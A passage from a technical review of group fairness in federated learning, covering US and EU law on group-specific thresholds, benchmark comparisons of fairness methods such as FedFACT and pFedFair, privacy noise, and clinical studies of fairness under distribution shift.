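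FedFACT's in-processing version has the same weakness, since its correction also depends on how likely a patient is to belong to each group. Its advantage is that the hospital never has to record or infer a patient's group when it makes a decision. Every method here still needs group data to measure disparity.

### Group thresholds in American law

In the United States, group-specific thresholds are legally riskiest in hiring. According to *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020), a 1991 amendment to Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cutoffs by race on employment-related tests. The ban applies even when an employer has a good business reason or a valid affirmative action purpose. An employer that used a model as such a test could hardly apply different thresholds to Black and white applicants.

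Courts have been more tolerant of separate standards for men and women in physical tests. *Gender-Normed Physical-Ability Tests Under Title VII* (Levin, 2018) discusses *Bauer v. Lynch*, in which a federal appeals court did not treat such standards as unlawful in themselves. That reasoning may not apply to a model that scores job applications.

The law is less clear about methods that use group membership only in training. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* argues that courts and agencies should let employers use some machine-learning fairness techniques to reduce disparities. This is a proposal, so employers can't rely on it as a defence.

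Outside employment, group adjustments sometimes occur despite the principle against them. Starr (2023) describes race-norming in the National Football League's concussion settlement, and race- and sex-specific statistics that courts use to calculate damages. These existing adjustments don't make a new one lawful.

Employers and lenders have also had a legal reason to reduce disparities. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately harms a protected group, even without proof of intent. The Supreme Court interpreted Title VII to include this doctrine in 1971, and Congress accepted that interpretation in 1991, according to an opinion on employment guidelines by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026). Kim and Eisler (2026) say the doctrine's wider status is contested. They argue that it should be easier to apply to algorithms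 than to people, because investigators can test an algorithm under controlled conditions.

No particular limit on the gap between groups guarantees legal compliance. Raghavan and Kim (2026) point out in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* that the 80% ratio of selection rates is not a legal rule. A company that set FedFACT's limits to reach that ratio could still face a claim.

Federal pressure on lenders to reduce disparities weakened in 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective July 21. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) warns that courts may disagree with the bureau's interpretation. Some states, including California, Massachusetts and New Jersey, keep their own strict rules, according to American Banker's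 *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. Banks now have less federal reason to set a different threshold for each group, and a bank that did so would risk a claim of intentional discrimination, because the Act still bars lenders from discriminating by race or sex.

### Group thresholds in European law

European Union law distinguishes between using group data and treating groups differently. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the processing of special categories of data, which include ethnicity, religion and health but not sex or age. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This helps developers measure disparities and train a fairer model, but it doesn't by itself permit a bank to look up each applicant's ethnicity and apply a different threshold.

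EU equality law prohibits direct discrimination and unjustified indirect discrimination, but allows some positive action for disadvantaged groups. In employment cases from the 1990s, the Court of Justice rejected automatic priority for equally qualified women, but accepted a preference that left room to consider each candidate individually. A fixed group threshold does not allow individual consideration unless someone reviews the individual case.

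## What federated experiments measured

On standard benchmark data, the best federated methods have closed most of the gap between groups while losing roughly 0.5 to 6 percentage points of accuracy. Older methods sometimes lost more than 10 points on the same data. The loss depends on the dataset, on how researchers divided it among clients, and on whether they closed the global gap, the local gaps or both.

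The main comparisons used these set-ups:

| Study | Data | Clients | Criterion | Local gap reported as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Adult, by sex | 2: people with and without a doctorate | Demographic parity | Average |
| | PublicCoverage, by race | 50 US states | Equal opportunity | Average |
| | 10,000 skin images, by sex | 5 age bands | Equalized odds | Average |
| Zhang and colleagues | COMPAS, Adult, CelebA, ENEM | 2 for COMPAS, otherwise 5, all artificial | Demographic parity | Maximum |
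| Lei and colleagues | Adult by sex, COMPAS by race | 5, artificial | Demographic parity | Each client's |
| Yang and colleagues | Census employment and income, by race or sex | 50 states and Puerto Rico | Equal opportunity, equalized odds | Average |

In PublicCoverage, the task is to predict from census data whether a person has public health insurance. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the model predicts whether the person is smiling. ENEM contains scores from the Brazilian college entrance exam.

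### Local limits, global limits and both

*The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* gives the clearest measurements of how much each kind of fairness limit reduces accuracy, because Duan and colleagues applied one post-processing method to the same model in three ways. They set each limit at one percentage point and averaged the results of five runs.

| | Accuracy | Average local gap (points) | Global gap (points) |
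|---|---|---|---|
| **Adult:** FedAvg | 84.5% | 28.7 | 22.6 |
| Global limit only | 81.0% | 15.5 | 0.3 |
| Local limits only | 81.0% | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Both | 81.0% | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| **PublicCoverage:** FedAvg | 77.8% | 10.3 | 6.2 |
| Global limit only | 76.6% | 16.3 | 0.1 |
| Local limits only | 76.5% | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Both | 76.4% | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| **Skin images:** FedAvg | 75.4% | 42.1 | 19.8 |
| Global limit only | 74.9% | 24.1 | 4.8 |
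| Local limits only | 69.5% | 11.6 | 16.1 |
| Both | 69.4% | 11.3 | 5.6 |

On PublicCoverage, the average state was less fair under the global limit alone than under FedAvg. The same thing happened in the earlier two-hospital example, where the linear program closed the global gap by turning away every A patient at one hospital. Adding local limits cut the average local gap from 16.3 points to 4.1 and lowered accuracy by a further 0.2 points, so the states would have had little reason to use the global limit alone.

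The choice between global and local limits matters much more for the skin images. The global limit reduced accuracy by half a point, and the local limits reduced it by about another five and a half points. Equalized odds is also demanding here because it requires the model to recognize each of four types of lesion equally often in men and women, within every age band.

Duan and colleagues compared their post-processing method with four methods that change the training: FairFed, FCFL, Fair-FATE and EquiFL. Fair-FATE adds a momentum term that favours fairer updates, and EquiFL adds a fairness penalty to each client's loss. On Adult, the four methods reached accuracies between 77.0% and 79.7%, compared with 81.0% for post-processing. Fair-FATE came closest, but its accuracy varied by 3.4 points between runs, so the 1.3-point gap is weak evidence that post-processing is more accurate.

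On PublicCoverage, FairFed, FCFL and EquiFL were as accurate as the new method but differed in their fairness gaps. FairFed, which aims only at global fairness, reduced the global gap to 0.3 points but left an average local gap of 9.1. Post-processing took under four minutes, including the FedAvg training, compared with eight minutes for FairFed and nearly three hours for FCFL.

### Eight methods on COMPAS

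Zhang and colleagues tested more methods on more datasets. In their first split, they drew each client's mix of groups at random from a distribution that makes the mixes very uneven. These are the results for COMPAS, with both global and local limits for the two versions of FedFACT:

| Method | Accuracy | Largest local gap (points) | Global gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 69.7% | 35.9 | 27.7 |
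| FairFed | 59.4% | 10.2 | 10.1 |
| FedFB | 58.1% | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| FCFL | 56.5% | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| praFFL | 59.9% | 9.7 | 8.2 |
| Duan and colleagues' method | 64.5% | 9.4 | 5.9 |
| FedFACT, in-processing | 61.2% | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| FedFACT, post-processing | 67.3% | 6.4 | 1.4 |

(praFFL trains personal models that reflect how each client wants to balance fairness against accuracy.)

To judge how good these figures are, it helps to compare them with a lottery. About 54% of COMPAS defendants did not reoffend, so predicting that nobody will reoffend is 54% accurate and leaves no gap. Suppose a court used the FedAvg model for a random 27% of defendants and made that constant prediction for the rest. Its accuracy would be

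$$0.27\times69.7\%+0.73\times54\%=58.2\%,$$

and its gaps would be 27% of FedAvg's, or 9.7 points locally and 7.5 globally. FedFB did slightly worse than this on all three measures. FCFL was no better than a lottery that used the model for 17% of defendants, and FairFed was less than a point above the line. On Adult, FedFB and FCFL beat the corresponding lottery by about two points, so their COMPAS results may reflect poor tuning or the small dataset more than a fault in the methods.

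FedFACT's post-processing is far above the lottery, but part of its lead over the in-processing methods comes from using race to make predictions. FedFACT's in-processing version, which does not use race, was 6.2 points less accurate on COMPAS, at 61.2%. The difference was 0.7 points on Adult, 0.9 on CelebA and 2.9 on ENEM. For a lender or employer that is not allowed to use group membership in its decisions, the relevant figure is the 61.2%, which is still slightly better than praFFL's accuracy and comes with smaller gaps.

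Duan and colleagues' method also uses group membership, so the comparison with FedFACT's post-processing is more even. Across four datasets and two splits, FedFACT was 0.3 to 4.0 points more accurate and had smaller local and global gaps in every case. This agrees with the earlier argument that moving a threshold usually loses less accuracy than overriding the model at random.

With limits of 4 points instead of zero, FedFACT's post-processing reached 68.0% accuracy on COMPAS and left a global gap of 6.5 points. Cutting the gap from 27.7 points to 6.5 lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, and cutting it further to 1.4 lowered accuracy by another 0.7. Accuracy fell more per point of gap removed in the second step, as Menon and Williamson's convexity result predicts. On Adult, the same change in the limits moved the global gap by only half a point and accuracy by less than 0.1 of a point.

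### The cost when clients differ more

Zhang and colleagues' second split varies the link between group and outcome across clients. It gives each client a random setting between 0.2 and 0.8 that determines its share of each combination of group and outcome. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each of the four combinations, and two clients have settings of 0.8 and 0.2. The first client receives 800 people from group A with the outcome and 200 without it, but 200 people from group B with the outcome and 800 without it. Its base rates are 80% for A and 20% for B. The second client's rates are reversed, and both groups have a base rate of 50% in the pooled data. Demographic parity therefore conflicts with accuracy at each client, although a perfect predictor would satisfy it on the pooled data.

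The table gives the accuracy cost of FedFACT with both kinds of limits, in percentage points below FedAvg on the same split.

| Dataset | Post-processing, uneven group mix | Post-processing, varying link | In-processing, uneven group mix | In-processing, varying link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 2.4 | 4.7 | 8.6 | 7.7 |
| Adult | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| CelebA | 2.1 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| ENEM | 1.3 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 6.8 |

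For post-processing, the drop in accuracy roughly doubled from the first split to the second on COMPAS and Adult but barely changed on CelebA and ENEM. FedAvg's largest local gap does not explain the difference. On ENEM, that gap was 9 points wider under the second split, yet the drop in accuracy hardly grew, while on Adult the gap was almost the same and the drop more than doubled. The clients' settings were random, so some datasets may have received a harsher split than others. The in-processing version followed a different pattern, with a smaller drop on COMPAS and a much larger one on ENEM.

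Duan and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on the same skin images, changing only the share of women at each of the five clients. They then tightened both limits from 30 points to 5.

| Share of women at the five clients | Accuracy lost, relative to its initial value | Approximate loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| 40% at every client | 5.5% | 4.5 |
| 20% to 60% | 7.9% | 6.1 |
| 10% to 90% | 8.1% | 6.2 |

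(The first loss is nearer 5.8%, because accuracy fell by 4.5 points from about 78.1%.)

The accuracy loss grew as the clients became less alike, but almost all of the increase came between the first two rows. With the local limits already at 5 points, tightening the global limit from 30 points to 5 did not reduce accuracy when every client had the same share of women, but reduced it by 0.3 points in the middle case and 1.8 points in the most uneven one. This fits the earlier result that local fairness leads to global fairness when the groups are spread evenly across clients.

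These figures are averages over ten runs on a single dataset, without margins of error, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

### Results for separate models

Lei and colleagues measured the smallest accuracy losses when they tested pFedFair on five clients. The majority group at client 1 was a minority in the combined data. The table shows the accuracy lost relative to FedAvg, in percentage points.

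| | Adult, client 1 | Adult, other clients | COMPAS, client 1 | COMPAS, other clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared fair model | 3.2 | 0.5 to 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| Fair model trained on own data | 3.2 | 1.6 to 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.1 to 3.0 |
| pFedFair | 0.4 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 to 0.8 |

The shared fair model was much worse for client 1 than for the other clients on Adult, as the theory behind pFedFair predicts, but not on COMPAS. The data therefore only partly support the theory's explanation of why separate models help, although they did help on both datasets. pFedFair also had smaller selection-rate gaps than the shared model, at most 1.8 points on Adult and 3.4 on COMPAS. (Lei and colleagues add the gaps in positive and negative predictions, which doubles the selection-rate gap, so these figures are half the published ones.) The comparison leaves out the global gap, which can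 remain when clients have different selection rates.

Sorting clients into clusters did less. Yang and colleagues compared Fair-FCA with the method it extends, which clusters clients by accuracy alone:

| Task and groups | Gap in true positive rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, by race | 7.8 to 7.0 points | 81.9% to 81.5% |
| Employment, by sex | 4.5 to 4.2 points | 81.9% to 81.6% |
| Income, by sex | 5.0 to 4.9 points | 75.1% to 74.9% |

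Fair-FCA lowered accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.4 points, but it also did little to reduce disparity. On the income task, accuracy fell by 0.2 points and disparity by 0.1. On PublicCoverage, Duan and colleagues reduced average local disparity by 6.2 points while losing 1.4 points of accuracy, a far larger reduction per point of accuracy lost, although the tasks differ. Fair-FCA's accuracy losses are also small partly because the starting point was already a personalized method instead of FedAvg. In plots that give fairness full weight, Fair-FCA reached local gaps similar to those of EquiFL and a post-processing method, without any explicit correction.

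Xin and colleagues report that OursFed improved group fairness by 28.61% with an accuracy loss of at most 2.7%. The 2.7% figure appears to be the average of a 5.4-point loss on COMPAS and no loss on Adult. Their "FedAvg" baseline seems to ignore how much data each client has, unlike the standard algorithm. OursFed's 80% accuracy on COMPAS was higher than that baseline's 68%, but lower than the 84% scored by the version that weights clients by data size.

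### Adding privacy noise

Post-processing requires clients to report counts for each group and outcome, and these could reveal something about individuals. Duan and colleagues therefore tested their method on Adult with random noise added to the reported statistics. The noise provides differential privacy, which means that adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any report by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy. For a client with $n_k$ records, the typical size of the noise is

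$$\frac{1}{n_k\,\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the shares reported by a hospital with 1,000 patients would typically be off by 2 percentage points. If B patients with complications make up 10% of its records, that error is a fifth of their true share. For a hospital with 50,000 patients, the typical error would be 0.04 points.

| $\varepsilon$ | Average local gap (points) | Global gap (points) | Accuracy |
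|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1.9 | 1.5 | 81.3% |
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 81.7% |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 81.3% |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 82.0% |
| 0.05 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 81.5% |
| FedAvg, uncorrected | 28.7 | 21.5 | 84.8% |

Adding noise for privacy reduced fairness here but left accuracy almost unchanged. The noise makes the figures in the server's linear program slightly wrong, so the server picks target rates that do not quite equalize the groups. Even with the most noise, the method removed about three quarters of the local fairness gap and two thirds of the global one.

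The small differences at the top of the table are not reliable. Without noise, the same method had a local gap on Adult of 1.9 points in this test but 3.9 in the main comparison, so a rise from 1.9 to 2.4 could be chance. The noise also protects only the reported statistics, not FedAvg's model updates, which can leak information too. Each person counts towards up to two of the statistics, so the overall privacy guarantee is nearer to $2\varepsilon$.

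### The same method in different papers

Several of these comparisons use the Adult dataset, so readers can check whether a method performs similarly each time. Each cell below gives accuracy, then the local and global gaps in points.

| Method on Adult | Duan and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, uneven group mix | Zhang and colleagues, varying link |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 84.5%; 28.7, 22.6 | 84.5%; 23.1, 17.7 | 85.3%; 23.6, 16.0 |
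| FairFed | 78.4%; 3.1, 3.0 | 80.7%; 14.3, 9.8 | 81.9%; 12.8, 10.7 |
| FCFL | 79.5%; 5.2, 5.5 | 81.9%; 14.6, 8.5 | 79.1%; 6.0, 5.3 |
| Duan and colleagues' method | 81.0%; 3.9, 0.3 | 81.1%; 5.9, 2.6 | 81.0%; 5.7, 2.9 |

FairFed removed nearly all of the disparity in the first column's results but left more than half of it in the second's. The two groups of researchers divided the data differently and chose their own settings. FairFed also allows clients to use any local correction, so two papers can test different methods under the same name. Duan and colleagues' method was the most stable of the four, although its global gap was much larger when others ran it.

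Reported accuracy on COMPAS varies even more. FedAvg scored 66% to 68% at the five clients in Lei and colleagues' test and 69% to 70% in Zhang and colleagues', but the weighted version scored 84% in Xin and colleagues' test. A difference that large suggests that the tests used different tasks or features, so OursFed's accuracy on COMPAS can't be compared with anyone else's.

In all of these studies, the people who proposed a method also ran the methods it was compared with. Zhang and colleagues published the range of settings they tried and plotted accuracy against fairness over many settings, which is better than comparing single points, but an independent benchmark would be more convincing.

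### Averages, maximums and small groups

An average of local gaps can hide how large the worst client's gap is, or give a tiny client too much weight. Duan and colleagues split the Adult dataset between two clients, one of which has only people with doctorates, little more than 1% of the dataset. The other client has nearly all the data, so its gap must be close to the global gap, which was 0.3 points when only the global gap was limited. The average local gap was 15.5 points, which implies a gap of about 31 points among people with doctorates, but the test set contains only about 120 of them.

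Zhang and colleagues report the largest local gap, so smaller gaps at other clients can't mask a large one, but the maximum is more sensitive to chance. They also measure each group against the whole population, so a 5-point local gap in one paper may be better or worse than a 5-point gap in the other.

They used only two clients for COMPAS and five for the other datasets, to have enough people for measuring local fairness. COMPAS has 6,172 defendants, and 40% of them were in the test set, or about 1,230 per client. With two equally large groups and selection rates near 50%, the standard error of a client's gap is

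$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{617}+\frac{0.25}{617}}\approx 2.8\text{ points}.$$

A separate test used 50 clients, so each would have about 49 people and a standard error of 14 points. Gaps tended to grow with the number of clients, and the post-processing results on COMPAS fluctuated widely.

Small groups also make a limit hard to enforce. Zhang and colleagues set FedFACT's limits at 1 point, but its largest local gap on COMPAS was 6.4 points under the first split and 6.8 under the second. Another of their tables reports a gap of 0.75 points under the second split with nearly the same settings. Duan and colleagues also set 1-point limits and measured local gaps of about 4 points on two datasets and 11 on the skin images. A hospital that must stay within a limit would have to set a stricter one and check the result on new patients.

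Small local samples become a bigger problem with stricter fairness criteria and more groups. Zhang and colleagues compared methods on equalized odds only globally, because measuring it locally requires many people with and without the outcome in each group. When they extended FedFACT to several outcomes and racial groups, some ways of dividing the data left clients with fewer than ten people from a group. Because in-processing learns from all clients' data, it then controlled local gaps better than post-processing, which had done better for yes-or-no outcomes.

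### Artificial clients and missing measurements

Researchers made most of the clients in these experiments by dividing a single dataset at random, by education or by age, so most clients do not correspond to real organizations. The census tasks use real states, but Yang and colleagues rescaled the features of six states to make them differ more in their main tests, and Heilmann and colleagues removed records in FeDa4Fair to strengthen the clients' biases. Such changes help show when a method fails, but they are little evidence of how often a real federation would meet those conditions. Clients made from one dataset also share its way of recording outcomes, while real hospitals may record outcomes differently from one another.

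The main comparisons also don't train the same fair method on the pooled data, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy loss comes from dividing the records and how much would occur anyway. FedFACT's post-processing lowered accuracy on Adult by 1.8 to 4.0 points. This is similar to some losses that Narla measured on pooled census data, so dividing the records may account for little of the loss. But the models and settings differ too much to subtract one figure from the other.

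Federated experiments almost never measured calibration. The main tables report accuracy and one kind of gap between groups, but not positive predictive values or any check of whether the scores are calibrated. FedFACT cannot enforce predictive parity, because its method requires disparities that are linear in the counts for each group. Demographic parity rules out sufficiency when base rates differ, but the tables don't show how far the models were from sufficiency.

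The experiments also leave out the rates for each group. FedFACT's post-processing nearly closed the gap between men and women on Adult, but it could have done so by predicting high incomes for more women, for fewer men, or both. If a bank used such a model to approve loans, approving fewer men to close the gap would be levelling down.

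## Evidence from hospitals, devices and changed populations

Most of the benchmark clients were artificial. Medical studies use clinical records, but researchers usually divide one database into simulated hospitals. *HIV-PrivFed* (Rahman, Adarbah and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which only 5.2% of 612 federated healthcare studies, or about 32, involved real-life applications. Researchers have published very little about group fairness in real deployments, and none of the studies below tested a group fairness method in a working federation.

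### Deaths in intensive care

Poulain, Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2023), in *Improving Fairness in AI Models on Electronic Health Records*, combined two corrections. During local training, adversarial debiasing trains a second classifier to predict each patient's race from the model's internal representation, and trains the model to make those predictions fail. The server then gives more weight to clients with smaller gaps between groups, whereas FairFed gives more weight to clients whose gap is close to the global one.

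Researchers predicted deaths among 14,857 intensive-care patients from one Boston hospital, with their records divided among five clients. In the uneven split, three clients had no Hispanic patients. They also used synthetic patients from the five most populous US states, with each state as a client. Disparity here is the standard deviation of true positive rates across five racial and ethnic groups.

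| | Accuracy | Spread of TPRs (points) | Lowest group TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intensive care, uneven split:** own data only | 74.4% | 11.0 | 64.4% |
| FedAvg | 77.1% | 4.9 | 73.5% |
| FairFed | 76.5% | 3.4 | 76.3% |
| Poulain and colleagues' method | 76.4% | 3.3 | 78.4% |
| **Synthetic patients:** own data only | 87.5% | 18.4 | 36.8% |
| FedAvg | 90.0% | 10.2 | 44.1% |
| FairFed | 89.5% | 6.6 | 50.9% |
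| Poulain and colleagues' method | 89.3% | 5.2 | 50.2% |

Joining the federation helped more than the fairness weights did. In the uneven split, joining raised accuracy by 2.7 points and more than halved the spread. Clients with no Hispanic patients could learn about this group only from other clients.

Compared with FedAvg, the new weights lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points across four cohorts and reduced the spread by a third to a half. The drop in accuracy is small partly because every row in the table, including FedAvg, already uses adversarial debiasing, so the comparison leaves out any accuracy lost to debiasing.

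The lowest TPR rose in all four cohorts, so the gaps did not narrow through levelling down alone. But the estimates are rough. The intensive-care data include only 336 Asian patients, about 67 in each test set, and only those who died count towards the TPR. The new method's advantage over FairFed is smaller than the variation between test sets.

### Men and women after cardiac arrest

In *FairFML*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) used data on 7,425 cardiac arrests from a North American registry to predict which patients would leave hospital in good neurological condition. They split the patients into four or six sites by race or by age, because they had no suitable partners for a real federation. The share of patients with a good outcome ranged from 7.5% to 12.6% across sites.

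FairFML adds a penalty to each site's loss that compares the scores of men and women with the same outcome. With $n_1$ patients in one group and $n_2$ in the other, it is

$$f(w)=\frac{1}{n_1n_2}\sum_{i\in\text{group 1}}\ \sum_{j\in\text{group 2}}\mathbf 1[y_i=y_j]\,(w\cdot x_i-w\cdot x_j).$$

(The printed formula lacks a square. Without one, a gap in one direction lowers the loss instead of raising it.)

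FairFML improved measures of demographic parity and equalized odds by up to 65% compared with a model trained on the pooled data, while the AUC fell by less than 0.02. AUC is the probability that a model gives a random patient with the outcome a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

The percentage improvement gives little indication of how large a gap remains. A 65% reduction could take a gap from 20 points to 7, or from 2 points to 0.7. The small loss in AUC results partly from the method, because Li and colleagues choose the range of penalty strengths by raising the penalty at each site until accuracy falls below a set limit, such as 99.5% of its original value. Because the AUC measures only ranking, it can stay the same while yes-or-no decisions become less accurate.

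Both clinical studies are consistent with the benchmark finding that partly reducing disparity often lowers accuracy only slightly. They don't show that closing the gaps completely would have as small an effect. In the benchmarks, the larger accuracy losses came mostly from strict limits, especially on demographic parity, or from requiring equalized odds at every client.

### Real hospitals and cities

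Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida (2026), in *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm*, predicted deaths in hospital using data from 99,987 stays at 49 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. They simulated the federation on one machine but kept the real boundaries between hospitals. Mortality ranged from 5.3% to 17.5% across the hospitals.

The models were trained without any fairness method, so the results show the disparities that a federation might start with. With Scaffold, a federated algorithm that corrects each client's updates for drift toward that client's own data, the AUC was 0.839 for patients under 65 and 0.788 for older patients. It ranged from 0.800 to 0.846 across racial and ethnic groups and was similar for men and women. Scaffold matched training on pooled data (0.819 against 0.818) and did at least as well as FedAvg for every group.

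In Chang and Shokri's experiments, models trained with Scaffold were less accurate than models that clients trained alone. Poor tuning may explain this, because Tertulino and colleagues found that Scaffold's best learning rate differed a hundredfold between two medical databases. In a second federation of 12 care units at one hospital, testing the model from FedAvg's last round instead of its best round lowered the AUC by 0.084. This drop is more than four times the largest loss in the cardiac arrest study, so careless testing could easily hide or exaggerate the effect of a fairness method.

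Fairness at a single hospital is hard to measure even with this much data. A hospital needed at least 100 deaths to take part, which left the smallest hospitals with about 25 deaths in their test sets. If these were split evenly between two groups, each with a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.8, the standard error of the TPR gap would be 16 percentage points. Such a hospital could not reliably distinguish a model with equal TPRs from one with a 20-point gap.

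Rahman and colleagues also used natural clients, which were 13 European cities in a survey of 4,716 men who have sex with men. The model predicted HIV status, and FedAvg had an AUC of 0.607, compared with 0.565 when cities trained alone. The study compared performance between cities but did not try to equalize it, and the estimates for individual cities were very uncertain.

To protect privacy, Rahman and colleagues added noise to the training itself. This reduced performance much more than in Duan and colleagues' test, where noise in the reported fairness statistics barely changed accuracy. The AUC was 0.629 to 0.650 when the privacy guarantee was too loose to be meaningful, but fell to 0.553 at $\varepsilon=8$ and 0.524 at $\varepsilon=4$. A small federation that must protect its model updates may therefore lose more performance from protecting privacy than from improving fairness.

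Healthcare research often studies fairness between hospitals instead of between patient groups. Half of the 38 studies reviewed in *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* addressed it. Work on medical images has begun to report results for each patient group, as *FairFedMed* (2025) does by race, language, ethnicity and gender. But many of the federations studied are simulated, including the one in *Enhancing segmentation fairness through curriculum learning and progressive loss*, whose sites all use data from a single set of radiographs.

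### Devices with different sensors

A poor sensor can create a gap between groups even if it is equally noisy for everyone. Suppose a model detects a skin lesion whenever its measured contrast with the surrounding skin is above zero. The true contrast is 2 units in group A and 1 unit in group B. If the camera's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 units, the model finds almost all lesions in A and 97.7% in B. With a cheaper camera that has twice as much noise, it finds 97.7% in A and 84.1% in B. The gap grows from about 2 to about 14 percentage points because the noise hides fainter lesions more often.

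In experiments with four or five clients, Selialia, Chandio and Anwar (2024), in *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning for Heterogeneous Devices*, added noise to the images at two of the clients. Their groups are classes of image, such as types of clothing, not groups of people. When all clients had clean images of everyday objects, FedAvg's true positive rate for the worst class was 72%. Adding noise at two clients lowered it to 54% there and, because all clients shared a model, to 64% at the clients with good sensors, whose images stayed clean.

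Their method, MWR, increases the weight of classes with high losses. After each round, a client multiplies a class's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with its loss. If the factor is $e^{0.5\,\text{loss}}$, the weight rises by 65% for a class with a loss of 1.0 and by 11% for one with a loss of 0.2. MWR also penalizes large model parameters, which might otherwise grow as the weights do, and checks that the best class's TPR stays above a threshold.

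| TPR of the worst and best class | FedAvg | MWR |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, clean clients | 64% and 92% | 68% and 93% |
| Everyday objects, noisy clients | 54% and 94% | 63% and 93% |
| Clothing, clean clients | 47% and 95% | 61% and 98% |
| Clothing, noisy clients | 40% and 95% | 66% and 96% |

MWR narrowed the gaps almost entirely by improving the worst class. On the everyday objects, it did only slightly better than the best competing method, which reached 69% at the clean clients and 61% at the noisy ones. Selialia and colleagues give no overall accuracy in their main results, so classes between the best and the worst may have lost performance. Real sensors also differ in more than noise, for example in colour and resolution.

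### Why fairness may not carry over to a new site

A hospital outside the federation may want to use the finished model. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) draws on earlier theory to set out when fairness carries over to a new site. Let $K$ be the site and $X$ all the model's inputs.

- The gap in selection rates stays the same if each group's features have the same distribution at both sites, $X\perp K\mid G$.
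- The equalized-odds gap stays the same if the features have the same distribution among people with the same group and outcome, $X\perp K\mid G,Y$.
- The error rate among people with the same features stays the same if those features imply the same risk at both sites, $Y\perp K\mid X$. The overall error rate can still change if some kinds of patient become more common.

In the running example, the model has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups. Suppose a new hospital has the same A patients, but something about its B patients differs:

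| Change in group B | TPR in B | FPR in B | Selection rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 | 32% |
| Base rate doubles to 40%, same features among patients with the same outcome | 0.80 | 0.20 | 44% |
| More patients have high-risk features, same risk for each score | 0.89 | 0.35 | 50% |
| Same features and base rate, weaker link between them and the outcome | 0.60 | 0.25 | 32% |

In the last row, the B patients have the same mix of features as before, so the model again selects 320 of the 1,000. As before, 200 will have complications, but the model selects only 120 of them instead of 160. The new hospital might, for instance, treat the early signs that the model relies on. The TPR is then $120/200=0.6$ and the FPR is $200/800=0.25$. There is now a 20-point gap in TPR, but the selection rates are unchanged, so a hospital that monitored only the model's inputs and decisions would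 miss it.

The second row shows that equalized odds can still hold after base rates change, but only if the mix of features stays the same both among patients with complications and among patients without them. If the base rate rises because more patients have high-risk features, as in the third row, the error rates usually change.

Changing only the proportion of A and B patients does not affect either group's error rates, but changing the mix of patients within a group can. For example, a model might have a TPR of 0.9 for younger B patients and 0.7 for older ones. If half of B's complications occur in each age group, B's TPR is 0.8. At a hospital where 80% of B's complications occur in older patients, B's TPR falls to 0.74.

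Fairness can also protect accuracy when the mix of groups changes. Suppose one model is 90% accurate for group A and 70% for group B, and another is 80% accurate for both. At a hospital where 90% of patients belong to A, the fairer model is 8 points less accurate overall (80% against 88%). At a second hospital, where 90% belong to B, it is 8 points more accurate (80% against 72%), a gain that a test at the first hospital would not show.

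### Skin conditions and intensive-care units

Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on 12,024 American cases to recognize skin conditions, then tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted a prediction as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. The largest accuracy gap between age groups grew from 1.05 percentage points in the United States to 12.86 in Colombia.

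To find out what had changed between the countries, the researchers compared patients' ages, then how common each medical condition was among patients of similar age and sex, and finally the images of patients who also had the same medical condition. All three differed, so none of the assumptions that would let fairness carry over held.

Their other test used intensive-care records from one Boston hospital. A model trained on 80% of the 17,641 patients in general units predicted which of 10,442 patients in cardiac units would stay longer than three days. Before any correction, the accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both kinds of unit. But for patients aged 45 to 64, the model was relatively inaccurate in the general units and relatively accurate in the cardiac units.

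They then adjusted the model's predictions to equalize error rates across age groups in the general units. The equalized-odds gap in those units fell almost to zero, and the accuracy gap fell to 0.8 points. In the cardiac units, the same adjustment increased the equalized-odds gap from 5 points to 16 and the accuracy gap to 11.4. The age pattern suggests that the gaps grew because a correction that favours a group where the model performs poorly for it can increase that group's advantage where the model already performs well for it.

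This was a hard test, because patients are in general and cardiac units for different reasons, and the model's inputs did not include those reasons. Moving a model between two similar general units might do less harm. Equalizing selection rates increased that gap only slightly in the cardiac units.

### Chest X-rays from several countries

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that proposed Fair-FCA, ran a larger test in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on images from other sites in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The models were trained to detect three conditions or the absence of any finding. Fairness meant missing disease in the same share of sick patients in each group.

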